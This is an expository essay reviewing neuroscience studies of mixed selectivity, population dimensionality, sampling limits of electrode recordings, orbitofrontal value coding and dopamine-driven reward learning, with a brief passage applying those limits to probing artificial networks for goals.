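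Groups limit dimensionality, and Posani and colleagues worked out by how much. If neurons formed k groups and all the neurons in a group behaved identically, the population would amount to k large neurons and could not span more than k directions. In looser groups, neurons differ from one another and add further directions. For M conditions and k randomly placed groups, the maximum dimensionality is

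Mk(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²),

where σ is the spread of neurons within a group. Dimensionality here means the participation ratio, which is low when a few directions account for most of the variance. With 16 conditions and four perfectly tight groups, the maximum is about 3. With σ equal to 1, it is nearly 8. The formula predicted the values in the recordings fairly well. It also shows that finding groups in a region would not be enough to establish that its code is low-dimensional.

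The main weakness of this study for the argument about goals is its task, which Posani and colleagues acknowledge was relatively simple. They also acknowledge that the mice often had more training than they needed. They note that artificial recurrent networks require groups of specialised units for complex tasks but not for simple ones, so recordings from animals that perform several difficult tasks might reveal more groups.

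Motivation may matter too. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Fusi says neurons "might respond in a different way" in a more emotional, real-world situation, where neuromodulators play a larger role. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that adjust the activity of many neurons at once. The mice turned a wheel for water, so they were presumably thirsty throughout, but none of the eight variables measured how thirsty they were. On average, those variables explained only about 16% of the variation in a neuron's activity, so the test could have missed neurons that specialise in some drive or emotion. The study is strong evidence that prefrontal neurons don't form groups according to the features of one simple task, but we learn much less from it about how they would respond if the animal's motivation changed.

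### What learning does to the code

The mice had finished training before the recordings, so the data can't show how the code developed. Wójcik and colleagues started recording when their two macaques first encountered the task. On each trial, the monkey saw a colour (blue or green) and then a shape (a square or a diamond). A reward followed a blue square or a green diamond, but not the other two combinations. This is the XOR problem again, because neither the colour nor the shape predicts the reward by itself.

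The monkeys only had to keep their gaze fixed, without choosing between responses, and looking away ended the trial. Over about five weeks, they looked away early more often on trials that would bring no reward, which shows that they were learning which pairs led to reward.

Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex during this experiment and divided the sessions into four stages. They compared the neurons with two idealised populations. Each neuron in the random population responds to an arbitrary mixture of colour, shape and their XOR combination. Neurons in the minimal population respond strongly only to the XOR combination, which is all that is needed to predict the reward. The real population was statistically indistinguishable from the random one in the first stage, but by the last stage it had moved well away from the random one and towards the minimal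 one.

Linear decoders showed the same trend. In this table, p is the probability of a drop at least as large as the observed one if learning had made no difference.

| What the decoder reads | Does it predict the reward? | Change from first to last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Only together with shape | Fell (p = 0.029) |
| Shape | Only together with colour | Fell (p < 0.001) |
| Width of the shape | No | Fell (p = 0.032) |
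| XOR of colour and shape | Yes | No significant fall (p = 0.813) |
| Average over all 35 equal divisions of the eight conditions | Not applicable | Fell (p = 0.01) |

The share of variance along the most important direction rose from 47% to 58%. The population's activity therefore became simpler, but 42% of the variance still lay in other directions.

Wójcik and colleagues offer an explanation based on energy. They show mathematically that the minimal population solves the task with the least total firing. Artificial networks that they trained to do the task while keeping their activity low arrived at the same solution.

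With learning, the population became less varied, as more of its neurons came to mix colour and shape in the same way. It would be misleading to call this a change from mixed to pure selectivity. In the minimal population, a neuron might fire for a blue square and a green diamond but not for the other pairs. The effect of shape depends on colour, so the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity for those two variables. We could call it pure only if we took "a reward is coming" as the variable. As Kaufman and colleagues warned, the label depends on which variables the experimenter picks.

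The reward also makes it hard to say what these neurons code, because the XOR combination that defines the rule also predicts the reward. Of the five kinds of code that an experimenter might find in the matching task, this one could be an expected outcome. It can't be a rule for choosing between responses, since the monkeys had no responses to choose between. Wójcik and colleagues recognise that signals related to reward or to preparing a movement could explain the result.

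Other work suggests this is a realistic worry. In *Mouse prefrontal cortex represents learned rules for categorization*, mice learned to respond to one category of stimuli and hold back from another. Neurons that preferred the "go" category also reflected the associated choice and reward, which the mice had learned before the category. A neuron can therefore seem to code a learned category when part of its response comes from the reward.

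To get around the problem, Wójcik and colleagues ran a second experiment with two new colours, pink and khaki, which played the same roles as blue and green. The colour now told the monkey which of two contexts it was in, and the context determined which shape would bring a reward. Because the colour appeared before the shape, the monkey couldn't yet know whether to expect a reward. Any code for the context at that moment therefore couldn't be a prediction of reward.

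At first, neurons' preferences for one context over the other with the old colours (blue and green) were not significantly correlated with their preferences with the new ones (pink and khaki). The correlation rose from −0.15 to 0.37 by the last stage, and for shape it rose from 0.15 to 0.48. A decoder trained to identify the context with the old colours also became better at identifying it with the new ones, and eventually did about as well as a decoder trained on the new colours. The set of colours the monkey was looking at, which did not affect the reward, became harder to decode.

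This is better evidence about separability than the first experiment provides. The monkeys' neurons came to represent the context in roughly the same direction whichever colours indicated it. A decoder could then read the context without information about the colours. The correlations of 0.37 and 0.48 are also low enough for individual neurons to respond differently to the two sets, so the shared direction did not require each neuron to specialise.

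The experimenters moved the electrodes between sessions and sampled new neurons each time, so they could compare populations at different stages but could not track changes in individual neurons. They recorded from only two monkeys, and several of the statistical results are modest. However, Wójcik and colleagues found a similar shift when they reanalysed older recordings from monkeys that had learned to match pictures.

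The result seems to conflict with the finding by Rigotti and colleagues that dimensionality was higher when monkeys remembered correctly. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain this. In many earlier experiments, monkeys learned a task in parts or switched between blocks in which different information mattered, which gave them a reason to keep track of information that was temporarily irrelevant. In the colour and shape task, the width of the shape never mattered, and there was only one rule to learn. This could also explain why activity in the mice's prefrontal regions remained high-dimensional after so much practice, since the side, contrast and block all helped them decide which way to turn the wheel.

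If this explanation is right, it's hard to predict how a brain would code a lasting goal. An animal has had more practice at pursuing food than at any laboratory task, which might favour a simple code. But it also has to combine that goal with almost every situation it meets, which might favour a high-dimensional one. We can't learn which effect would be stronger from an experiment with a single rule.

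### Value in the orbitofrontal cortex

Value is the variable closest to motivation among those neuroscientists commonly study in prefrontal cortex. Much of the research on value concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, which sits just above the eye sockets and is involved in comparing rewards. Researchers disagree about whether the code there is mixed even at the level of individual neurons.

Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, analysed 1,008 neurons from two monkeys that chose between varying amounts of two juices. The monkeys' choices showed how much they valued each juice relative to the other. In one session, a monkey treated one unit of its preferred juice as equal to 1.9 units of the other. Some neurons fired more when the monkey was offered more of one juice. Others tracked which juice it chose, and a third kind tracked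 the value of the chosen offer, whichever juice it was. This last kind comes close to encoding how much an outcome is worth to the animal.

To find out whether these groups were really separate, Onken and colleagues first had to improve on the usual method. Researchers had tested how well each of two variables explained each neuron's responses, then looked for a gap between the neurons better explained by one variable and those better explained by the other. Onken and colleagues used artificial data to show that this method can find a gap within a single group. If the points form a banana shape with the two variables at its tips, a third variable nearby can account for the points in the middle, so the banana seems to split in two.

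Their alternative groups the responses before considering any variables. They represented each response as a point in a space with one dimension for each type of trial, and rescaled the points so that only the response's pattern mattered, not its strength. They then divided the points into clusters and searched for the set of variables that best reproduced those clusters. They concluded that the neurons do form groups, which correspond to the value of each offer, the choice and the chosen value.

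Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, reached a similar conclusion in rats. They found distinct groups of orbitofrontal neurons, each of which matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in a decision. They also found that neurons that send their output to the striatum carried a sustained signal of one variable, the overall value of an option. This second result is harder to dismiss as a product of the clustering method, because the experimenters used anatomy to pick out the neurons.

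Benjamin Hayden's group makes the opposing case. *Robust mixture modeling reveals category-free selectivity in reward region neuronal ensembles* (Blanchard, Piantadosi and Hayden, 2018) used data from several cortical and striatal regions of animals making economic choices. Its statistical model could sort neurons into as many types as the data supported, but it found only two in every case. One type included all the neurons that responded to the task, with multiple kinds of selectivity, and the other included those that didn't respond. Hayden also told The Transmitter that in a risky choice task, the brain weighs value using a diverse population of neurons, not the cluster of abstract value neurons that many people expect.

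These studies differ in species, tasks and methods, so they don't contradict each other outright. The survey of the mouse cortex found no groups in prefrontal regions, but it doesn't settle the matter because the value of an offer was not among its eight variables. Liam Paninski, who worked on that survey, suspects that single electrodes may have missed less active, less specialised cells in some of the studies that found specialists.

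Another difficulty is that decision variables tend to vary together. An animal usually chooses the more valuable offer, so a neuron that responds only to the value of one juice will also tend to fire more when the animal chooses that juice. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex is Agnostic*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how much the categorical assumption matters for other conclusions. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa co-authored both this paper and the study by Onken and colleagues. The team had previously assigned each neuron in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex to a single variable, but now they allowed each neuron to be assigned several.

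The recordings came from 14 mice. Each mouse smelled two odours, which indicated the type and amount of juice on offer, and licked one of two spouts to choose. Of 9,347 neurons, 2,708 responded to the task. Livi and colleagues fitted the activity of each responsive neuron with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises every variable it uses and tends to keep only the most useful ones. It kept one variable for 48% of these neurons and two or more for 52%.

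Livi and colleagues warn against reading too much into the split between pure and mixed neurons, because it depends on noise and on how the variables correlate in the task. Correlated variables can make a pure neuron look mixed, while a penalty on extra variables can hide weak influences and make a mixed neuron look pure. Livi and colleagues also cite a 2025 conference poster by Crimmins and colleagues, which reports that most orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys are mixed but that the population code is categorical for some variables but not others.

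Their other conclusions hardly changed. Neurons in the upper layers of the cortex still tended to carry the value of a particular juice, and neurons in a deeper layer still tended to carry the side the mouse would choose. Juice values still appeared in the upper layers before values tied to the left or right side appeared in the deeper one. The functional connections between neurons pointed in much the same directions as before. So the orbitofrontal cortex can have an orderly arrangement of decision signals even if half its neurons carry more than one, and knowing only that those neurons are mixed would not reveal the arrangement.

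### Mixed neurons with separable signals

Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, addressed the question of subspaces directly. They offered two monkeys zero to eight drops of juice for holding their gaze still for several seconds. This takes effort, so the monkeys often rejected small offers by looking away, and sometimes accepted an offer but gave up midway. The task therefore tested whether a reward was worth working for, not only which of two rewards was better.

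Kimmel and colleagues recorded 68 units in one monkey and 342 in the other, where a unit is one neuron or several that the electrode couldn't separate. They measured how strongly each unit responded to the size of the offer, the monkey's choice and the reward it could expect after that choice. They found no sign that units specialized in one variable. Units responded to two or more variables much more often than specialized units would, and about as often as expected if each variable affected units independently of the others. An analysis of single neurons gave the same result, so the mixing was not just a result of combining several cells in one unit.

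But the variables were largely separable across the population. For each variable, Kimmel and colleagues took a weighted sum of the units' activity, weighting each unit by how strongly it responded to that variable. These weights define a direction in activity space, and the directions for different variables were at most modestly correlated. A downstream neuron could therefore recover mainly the offer size, or mainly the choice, by applying suitable fixed weights to its inputs, even though no single input carried only that variable.

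"Separable" has a fairly weak meaning here. The statistical test showed that the directions were not just noisy copies of one another, but they could still partly overlap. Kimmel and colleagues imposed exact right angles between the directions for later analyses, rather than finding them in the data. The code also changed over time. The signal for the size of the offer was strong just after the offer appeared but had gone from its original direction within 1.5 seconds, and information about the previous trial moved to different directions. A decoder trained to read one variable at one moment could therefore fail later, although the signals were generally stable for as long as the monkey needed them.

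Mouille and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for task and position in the frontal eye field, which fits the same pattern. Together, this result and the shared code for context that Wójcik and colleagues' monkeys developed count against the idea that mixed neurons imply mixed subspaces.

Posani and colleagues point out that a code can have the maximum shattering dimensionality and still support generalisation as a simpler code does. For the mouse that smells fruit on a companion's breath, suppose the code starts out flat, with the breath moving activity by one unit in one direction and the fruit moving it by one unit at right angles to that. If activity in the two mismatch conditions also shifts by 0.2 units in a third direction, the four points no longer lie on a plane. With little enough noise, a linear decoder can then separate them in every possible way, including matches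 from mismatches. But the fruit still moves activity mostly in its original direction, so a decoder that has learned to tell the fruits apart under banana breath will still get them right under strawberry breath.

So the premise still holds as a claim about neurons. As far as anyone has found, most task-related neurons in monkey lateral prefrontal cortex and mouse prefrontal regions don't belong to specialised groups, though practice at a single rule can make their responses more alike. The claim is still disputed for the orbitofrontal cortex, where some variables may have specialised neurons and others not. The premise has little support as a claim about subspaces, since tasks, contexts, choices and values all turned out to be at least partly separable when researchers looked for their directions. None of these experiments varied a goal that lasts across tasks, so nobody has yet tested whether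 such a goal has a direction of its own.

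## What can recordings from a sample of neurons establish?

If a lasting goal did have its own direction in prefrontal activity, or its own small group of cells, the usual methods might not reveal it. The studies of lateral prefrontal cortex described so far each recorded a few hundred of the region's many millions of neurons, while the animals performed one or two tasks. Sampling so few neurons and tasks makes the code look more mixed than it is in some ways and less mixed in others.

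### Which cells an electrode picks up

An electrode can detect a neuron only when the neuron fires. Software then uses small differences in shape to assign each spike to a cell, and it needs many spikes from a cell to estimate their shape. Neurons that fire rarely therefore tend to be missed. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough idea of the loss. If a modern probe picks up cells within 50 micrometres, its average yield of 116 presumed excitatory neurons implies about 42,000 per cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The known density is about 90,000, so the probes probably missed more than half of the cells within range.

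Siegle and colleagues also compared electrode recordings with calcium imaging, in which a microscope films neurons carrying a fluorescent protein that brightens when calcium enters a firing cell. Quiet cells are visible too. Mice in both groups saw moving gratings, still gratings, natural scenes and film clips. In the electrode data, about 40% of the cells belonged to a class that responded reliably to all four, and every class responded to at least one. With imaging, only about 10% of cells responded to all four, and the largest class responded to none.

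Someone with only the electrode data would have concluded that many cells in the visual cortex respond to a wide range of stimuli. But imaging is biased too, because the calcium signal exaggerates bursts of spikes and often misses single ones, which makes cells look more selective than they are. The two methods agreed better when Siegle and colleagues kept only the most cleanly sorted cells from the electrode data.

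Liam Paninski suspects in The Transmitter that electrodes can also make a population look too specialised, by missing neurons that respond to many variables but fire little. One of the imaging results fits his suspicion, since the most active cells were more responsive and more sharply tuned than the rest. So electrode bias is a reason to distrust the exact proportions of mixed and pure cells, but we don't know which way to correct them.

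If spike-sorting software mistakenly merges a cell that responds only to the rule with a cell that responds only to the picture, the result looks like one mixed neuron. Its firing rate is the sum f(rule) + g(picture), so the mixing is linear. Merging such cells can't produce the nonlinear mixing that Rigotti and colleagues found.

Spike sorting can also hide information when it merges two cells into one. In *Efficient and reliable spike sorting from neural recordings*, Suárez-Barrera, Bayones and colleagues (2025) re-sorted recordings from monkeys that had to compare the lengths of two time intervals. One apparent neuron in premotor cortex, which seemed to carry no meaningful information about the first interval, turned out to be two cells. After longer intervals, one fired more and the other, after an early response, fired less, so their signals had largely cancelled out. In another premotor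 area, the new method found 228 neurons where an older one had found 145, and it was better at finding cells that fire slowly.

Noise can make a neuron that responds to only one variable look mixed. Suppose an experimenter tests such a neuron for seven other variables, each at the usual 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. A stricter threshold reduces this risk but makes weak, real influences harder to detect. Noise also shifts the average activity measured in each condition slightly, so points that lie on a plane appear to lie off it, and the dimensionality seems higher than it is. Rigotti and colleagues therefore needed equally noisy simulated neurons for comparison.

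### Neurons from different days

Experimenters often can't record enough neurons at once, so they combine neurons from separate sessions into a pseudo-population. They match up trials of the same condition and treat the neurons as if they had been recorded at the same time. This preserves each neuron's average response to each condition but loses the correlations between neurons on individual trials.

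To see why this matters, suppose n neurons all prefer the same condition. Each one's firing varies between trials with variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

With 100 neurons and a correlation ρ of 0.1, the variance of their average is 0.109σ². In a pseudo-population the correlation is zero, so the variance is 0.01σ², about eleven times too small. Adding neurons to the pseudo-population would shrink the variance towards zero, whereas in a real brain it would never fall below ρσ². A decoder tested on a pseudo-population can therefore look more accurate than it could be in the animal.

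The error is in the opposite direction if the neurons prefer different conditions. A decoder then subtracts one group's activity from the other's, which cancels fluctuations they share. Losing the correlations therefore makes the decoder look worse. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* explains that correlations can increase a population's information, reduce it or leave it unchanged. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures* reports that correlations in the visual cortex of awake mice reduced the information that hundreds of neurons carried about the direction of a moving pattern.

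In prefrontal cortex, decoding seems to depend little on whether the neurons were recorded together. *Asynchronous firing and off-states in working memory maintenance* tested this directly by comparing neurons recorded together with 100 pseudo-populations made by shuffling the same neurons' trials, and decoding accuracy was very similar. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* pooled neurons across animals and found qualitatively similar results in groups of up to 13 neurons recorded together.

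But pseudo-populations are a more serious problem for anyone looking for a goal. If a monkey's desire for juice rises and falls during a session, the activity of the neurons that encode it should rise and fall together. In a simultaneous recording, this shared variation could reveal a direction in neural activity that represents the desire, even if the experimenter never manipulated it. In a pseudo-population, the same variation looks like unrelated noise in each neuron.

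Rigotti and colleagues also enlarged their population of 237 neurons by relabelling the objects. For example, they might take a real neuron's responses to objects A, B, C and D and assign them to trials with objects B, D, A and C. There are 24 ways to order four objects, so each real neuron can produce many artificial ones.

Relabelling the objects is reasonable if the brain treats them alike, so that for every neuron that responds more to A there is probably a similar one that responds more to B. It also can't turn pure neurons into mixed ones, since a neuron that responds only to the first object still does so after relabelling. But it could exaggerate the variety of the population. If every real neuron had responded to the same combination of objects, the relabelled neurons would respond to different combinations and add dimensions that the real population lacked. Rigotti and colleagues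 checked for this and found no artificial dimensions. Even so, relabelling can only produce variants of the recorded neurons, so if none of the 237 carried information about the monkey's thirst, none of the artificial ones would either.

### Cells too rare to catch

A small group of cells might be dedicated to a goal. If they make up a fraction f of a region, and an experimenter records n cells at random, the chance of recording none of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for the 58 single neurons that Mouille and colleagues isolated in the frontal eye field, the 237 in Rigotti and colleagues' study, and the 1,008 that Onken and colleagues analysed in orbitofrontal cortex.

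| Dedicated fraction of cells | 58 recorded | 237 recorded | 1,008 recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 56% | 9% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 79% | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 98% | 90% |

A sample of a few hundred neurons is unlikely to miss every cell dedicated to a function if those cells make up 1% of the region. It could easily miss them if they make up only one in a thousand. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one cell that rare, an experimenter would need to record about 3,000 neurons.

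These figures are too generous because they assume that every cell is equally likely to be sampled, independently of the others. Dedicated cells might sit together in a spot that the electrode never reached. They might also fire only when the animal's motivation changes, and be nearly silent during an ordinary session. Analysts sometimes exclude nearly silent cells. *Neurons embedded in loop‐like motifs act as central hubs for brain‐wide integration*, a study of mice making choices, excluded 3,834 of around 30,000 units because they fired 100 spikes or fewer during the task. That is about 13% of the units, far more than the 1% that a few hundred recordings could at best rule out.

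An experimenter also has to recognise the dedicated cells, and two or three in a sample of 237 wouldn't form a visible cluster. Kaufman and colleagues warn that tests for groups of neurons quickly lose power as the number of coding dimensions grows, and they recommend calculating what a test could have detected before concluding that there are no groups.

Targeting a suspected cell type directly is more efficient. *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* notes that imaging can target rare cell types that are hard to find with electrodes, because experimenters can restrict the fluorescent protein to cells of one type. To do this, they need to know which type to look for.

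### What the task leaves out

The number of conditions in a task also limits the dimensionality we can find, however many neurons we record. A task with c conditions gives c points in activity space. If we subtract their mean from each point, the results add up to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the others. The points therefore span at most c − 1 dimensions, or seven for a task with eight conditions.

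Shattering dimensionality likewise covers only the 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two equal groups. The limit may be lower in practice because, as Kaufman and colleagues point out, neighbouring values of a continuous variable, such as two similar levels of brightness, tend to evoke similar responses and so don't count as fully independent conditions.

When measured dimensionality reaches its maximum, the limit therefore comes from the number of task conditions rather than from the neural code. The monkeys' neurons reached the full 24 dimensions in the memory task, which shows that the population could support at least 24 but not how many more. Similarly, a low value in a simple task is weak evidence that the brain's code is simple.

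For goals, the most important limit is that recordings can't show how a neuron responds to something the experimenter held constant. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is the sum of a part that depends on the task condition and a part, g·w, that depends on the monkey's thirst, w. If thirst stays the same, g·w is the same in every condition, and subtracting the neuron's mean rate removes it. A neuron that fires twice as fast when the monkey is thirsty would then be indistinguishable from one with a high baseline.

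Recording more neurons can't solve this problem, but a better experiment could. If the experimenter ran all eight conditions once when the monkey was thirsty and once when it was less thirsty, there would be 16 conditions and up to 15 dimensions. The experimenter could then fit a decoder to tell the two states apart in half of the task conditions and test it on the other half. If it still worked, thirst would have its own direction, at least within that task. The experimenter would need to alternate the two states or use two different juices, because if the monkey simply became less thirsty as it drank during a session, it would also be getting tired, and the electrodes could shift in the tissue.

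### A million neurons

Larger recordings reduce the risk of missing something. Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex almost simultaneously. The mice had no task and could run on a treadmill or groom. Half of the variance in neural activity lay in 16 dimensions related to the animals' behaviour. But the number of dimensions with a reliable signal kept rising as the team included more neurons, with no sign of levelling off.

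Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* adds that more than 90% of the dimensions had no connection to the animals' movements or what they sensed. Activity in these dimensions was spread across the cortex, without distinct clusters, and changed over periods from less than a second to minutes. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, says this activity might be related to internal states "such as hunger or motivation", but that his team doesn't know what it is for.

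Some of the unexplained dimensions might reflect goals, but so far that's only a guess. Experimenters could test it by making the mice hungry, then feeding them, and seeing whether activity moved along any of those dimensions. Even if it did, this wouldn't favour the view that goals are mixed with other signals, because a population with thousands of dimensions has room for a hunger direction at right angles to those for movement and sensation.

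Other measurements give much lower numbers. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, used the participation ratio, as Posani and colleagues did. For N neurons it equals

N / [1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)],

where v measures how unevenly the variance is shared among neurons, m is the average covariance between pairs, and s is how widely those covariances vary. All three are relative to the neurons' average variance. If m and s stay the same as N grows, the ratio approaches 1/(m² + s²). To take made-up values, if v² is 1 and m² + s² is 0.01, the ratio is about 58 for 275 neurons and 98 for 10,000, and it can never exceed 100.

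Dahmen and colleagues estimated these quantities from recordings of 125 to 520 neurons in the mouse visual cortex and found that the ratio would level off by a few thousand neurons. They checked the method on imaging data from the frontal cortex, where predictions from 275 neurons were fairly close to the actual values for up to 10,000. An earlier study of primate visual cortex, *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, likewise reports that tens of neurons were enough to identify the dominant patterns of shared activity.

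These results are compatible with the million-neuron study because the two use different measures. Manley and colleagues counted every dimension with a reliable signal, however small, whereas directions with little variance barely affect the participation ratio. Small samples may therefore be enough to find the main patterns in a population's activity but miss thousands of weaker ones. It's hard to say whether a goal would be a main pattern or a weak one. Hunger might affect much of the cortex strongly, or it might need only a faint signal that the right downstream cells can detect.

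Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, argues that a single dataset can have several correct dimensionalities. One is the number of recorded neurons, and another is the number of straight-line directions that the activity occupies. A third is the number of coordinates needed to locate the activity within that space, which can be lower than the number of directions if the activity lies on a curved surface. He compares this to an origami crane, which is a two-dimensional sheet of paper folded into a three-dimensional shape. In recordings of more than a hundred grid cells, which help rats to navigate, the activity occupied about six directions but lay on a two-dimensional surface shaped like a doughnut. So calling the cortex "high-dimensional" means little without stating the measure and the task.

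### From decoding to use

Even a perfect recording would not show whether the brain uses the information that a decoder extracts. An experimenter fits a decoder by adjusting its weights to match the known correct answers on many trials. The cells that receive a region's output may weight their inputs differently, or may not use the variable at all. The signal might also be a side effect, such as activity caused by a movement that the animal has already begun.

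If a population reaches maximum dimensionality over 24 conditions, a linear decoder can divide the conditions into two groups in any of the 16.8 million possible ways. Nearly all of these groupings are arbitrary, and no one thinks the monkey's brain uses them all. Decoding a particular variable from such a high-dimensional code is therefore weak evidence that the variable matters to the animal.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the activity and observing how behavior changes. Suppose experimenters had found a direction for thirst. They could take a monkey that had drunk enough, push its neural activity towards the thirsty end of that direction, and see whether it started working for juice again. If it did so under both the match and nonmatch rules, and applied each rule as accurately as before, then the push would have changed its motivation without affecting its use of the rules. A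 second intervention that disrupted the rule but left the desire for juice intact would complete a double dissociation, the standard evidence that two functions are separable.

Mixed selectivity makes causal experiments difficult. Silencing a mixed neuron removes every signal it carries, so shutting down a whole area can show that the area matters but not which of its signals matter. To test one signal, experimenters would need to adjust many cells at once, each by the right amount. Kaufman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that causal experiments "would also benefit the field", because the advantages of nonlinear mixing were still hypotheses.

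### Every unit in view

Many of these problems disappear in an artificial network. Researchers can read every activation exactly, for as many inputs as they like, so they don't miss quiet units or combine units from different days. They can also change any activation and rerun the same input without noise between trials.

But they still sample the inputs. If one input in 10,000 would activate some goal, a test with 1,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of including none that do, by the same formula as for rare cells. The number of conditions also still limits the result, since average activations for eight kinds of prompt span at most seven dimensions after subtracting the mean, even in a layer with thousands of units. And if every prompt leaves the network's goal unchanged, the goal contributes the same amount to every activation pattern and cancels out when the patterns are compared,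 as the monkey's thirst did.

A probe, which is a decoder fitted to a network's activations, can mislead in the same way as a decoder fitted to neurons. Shi and colleagues use a scale to grade claims about features, and a successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, that the information is present. To show that the network's behaviour depends on a feature, researchers need to alter the feature and measure the effect.

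Researchers may not know which features to look for. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to describe each activation pattern as a combination of a few directions from a large set, without labels for what the directions mean. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that kept these directions close to their random starting values. The resulting autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A researcher who found a direction labelled "goal" this way would therefore need to edit the activations along it and compare the effect with that of an equally large edit along a random direction.

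## What do dopamine, the basal ganglia and the hypothalamus contribute to having a goal?

Researchers have stimulated cells outside the cortex and made mice that had already drunk enough start drinking again. Whether an animal pursues food or water seems to depend heavily on such cells, on dopamine neurons and on the basal ganglia, and an electrode in prefrontal cortex doesn't record from any of them.

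### From a need to a drive

When an animal loses water, its body fluids become saltier. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ*, describe how two small structures beside one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities detect this change. The structures send signals to two areas of cortex, which produce the feeling of thirst, and to the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, body temperature and hormones. The cells that sense a lack of food, called AgRP neurons after a protein they make, are in the hypothalamus itself. They respond to hormones that reflect how well fed the animal is.

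Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, stimulated both kinds of cell in mice. They used optogenetics, which involves giving chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and then shining light through a thin fibre to make them fire. When they stimulated thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, one of the two salt-sensing structures, mice with access to water licked 508 times on average, compared with 3 times for controls. *TMEM63B channel is the osmosensor required for thirst drive* reports that silencing a group of neurons in the same organ stopped dehydrated mice from drinking, but not from taking in salt.

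Hunger neurons are very active in a hungry mouse, but they go quiet within seconds when the mouse sees or smells food, often before it takes a bite. To find out how they could still drive eating, Chen and colleagues used light to stimulate them for an hour in well-fed mice with no food available, then turned off the light and offered food. The mice ate almost as much as they did after an overnight fast. Even one minute of stimulation raised their intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. Longer stimulation increased the effect, up to about half an hour, and a 30-minute wait before the food arrived weakened it only modestly. Thirst neurons had no such lasting effect, since an hour of stimulation beforehand did not make mice drink more.

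The stimulated mice would also work for food. They had learned to press a lever for pellets, and in the test each pellet required more presses than the one before. After an hour of stimulation, they pressed the food lever an average of 223 times and a second lever, which did nothing, 28 times. So the stimulation made them eat when food was in front of them and press the right lever when they had to earn it, rather than simply making them restless.

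This drive resembles a goal more closely than a code for a rule does, because it led to different actions depending on how the mouse could get food. The mice also ate more the first time these cells were stimulated, so the effect did not depend on learning what the stimulation meant. But the stimulation didn't teach the mice which lever to press, which they had learned earlier.

### How an animal learns what leads to reward

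Dopamine is central to the leading account of such learning. The main dopamine neurons are in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, and send fibres to the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that takes in most of the signals from the cortex. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, review the evidence that these neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before. The formula comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards:

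δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here s is the animal's previous situation, s′ is its new one, and r is the reward it receives between the two. V is the total future reward it expects from a situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. After each step, the animal adjusts its expectation by a fraction α of the error δ, so V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ.

Suppose a thirsty monkey sees a cue and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5. The cue comes at unpredictable moments, so we can treat the value of waiting for it as zero, and nothing further happens after the juice. On the first trial, the monkey expects nothing from the cue, so the error is 0 when the cue appears and 1 when the juice arrives. The value of the cue then rises to 0.5, and learning continues like this:

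| | First trial | Second trial | Third trial | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the cue at the start | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Error when the cue appears | 0 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.9 |
| Error when the juice arrives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

After learning, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 if the cue appears but the juice doesn't, and 1 again if the juice arrives without the cue.

Dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern closely. They fire a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned what the cue means, the burst comes at the cue instead. If the juice then fails to arrive, the neurons fire less than usual. In mice, the response to a predicted reward shrinks but usually doesn't disappear, perhaps because mice are worse at judging time or have had less training. The pattern arises partly because inhibitory neurons beside the dopamine neurons signal how much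 reward the animal expects. Experiments that stimulated these inhibitory neurons showed that they subtract the expected amount from the dopamine response, much as the formula subtracts V(s).

An older rule compared only the reward on each trial with the average of past rewards. It could not explain how a light gains value by predicting a tone that predicts juice, because the juice never directly follows the light. With the formula above, the tone produces a positive error, which raises the value of the light. An animal can therefore learn to pursue things several steps away from food or drink.

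Bech and colleagues also describe how dopamine might turn these errors into actions. Suppose a monkey hears a tone, pulls a lever and unexpectedly gets juice. Neurons that respond to the tone have just excited certain cells in the striatum. The juice sets off a burst of dopamine, which strengthens the recently active connections onto those cells. When the cells fire, they inhibit neurons that normally hold back the brain's movement centres, which allows a movement. The next time the monkey hears the tone, it is more likely to pull the lever. Many details of this account are still uncertain.

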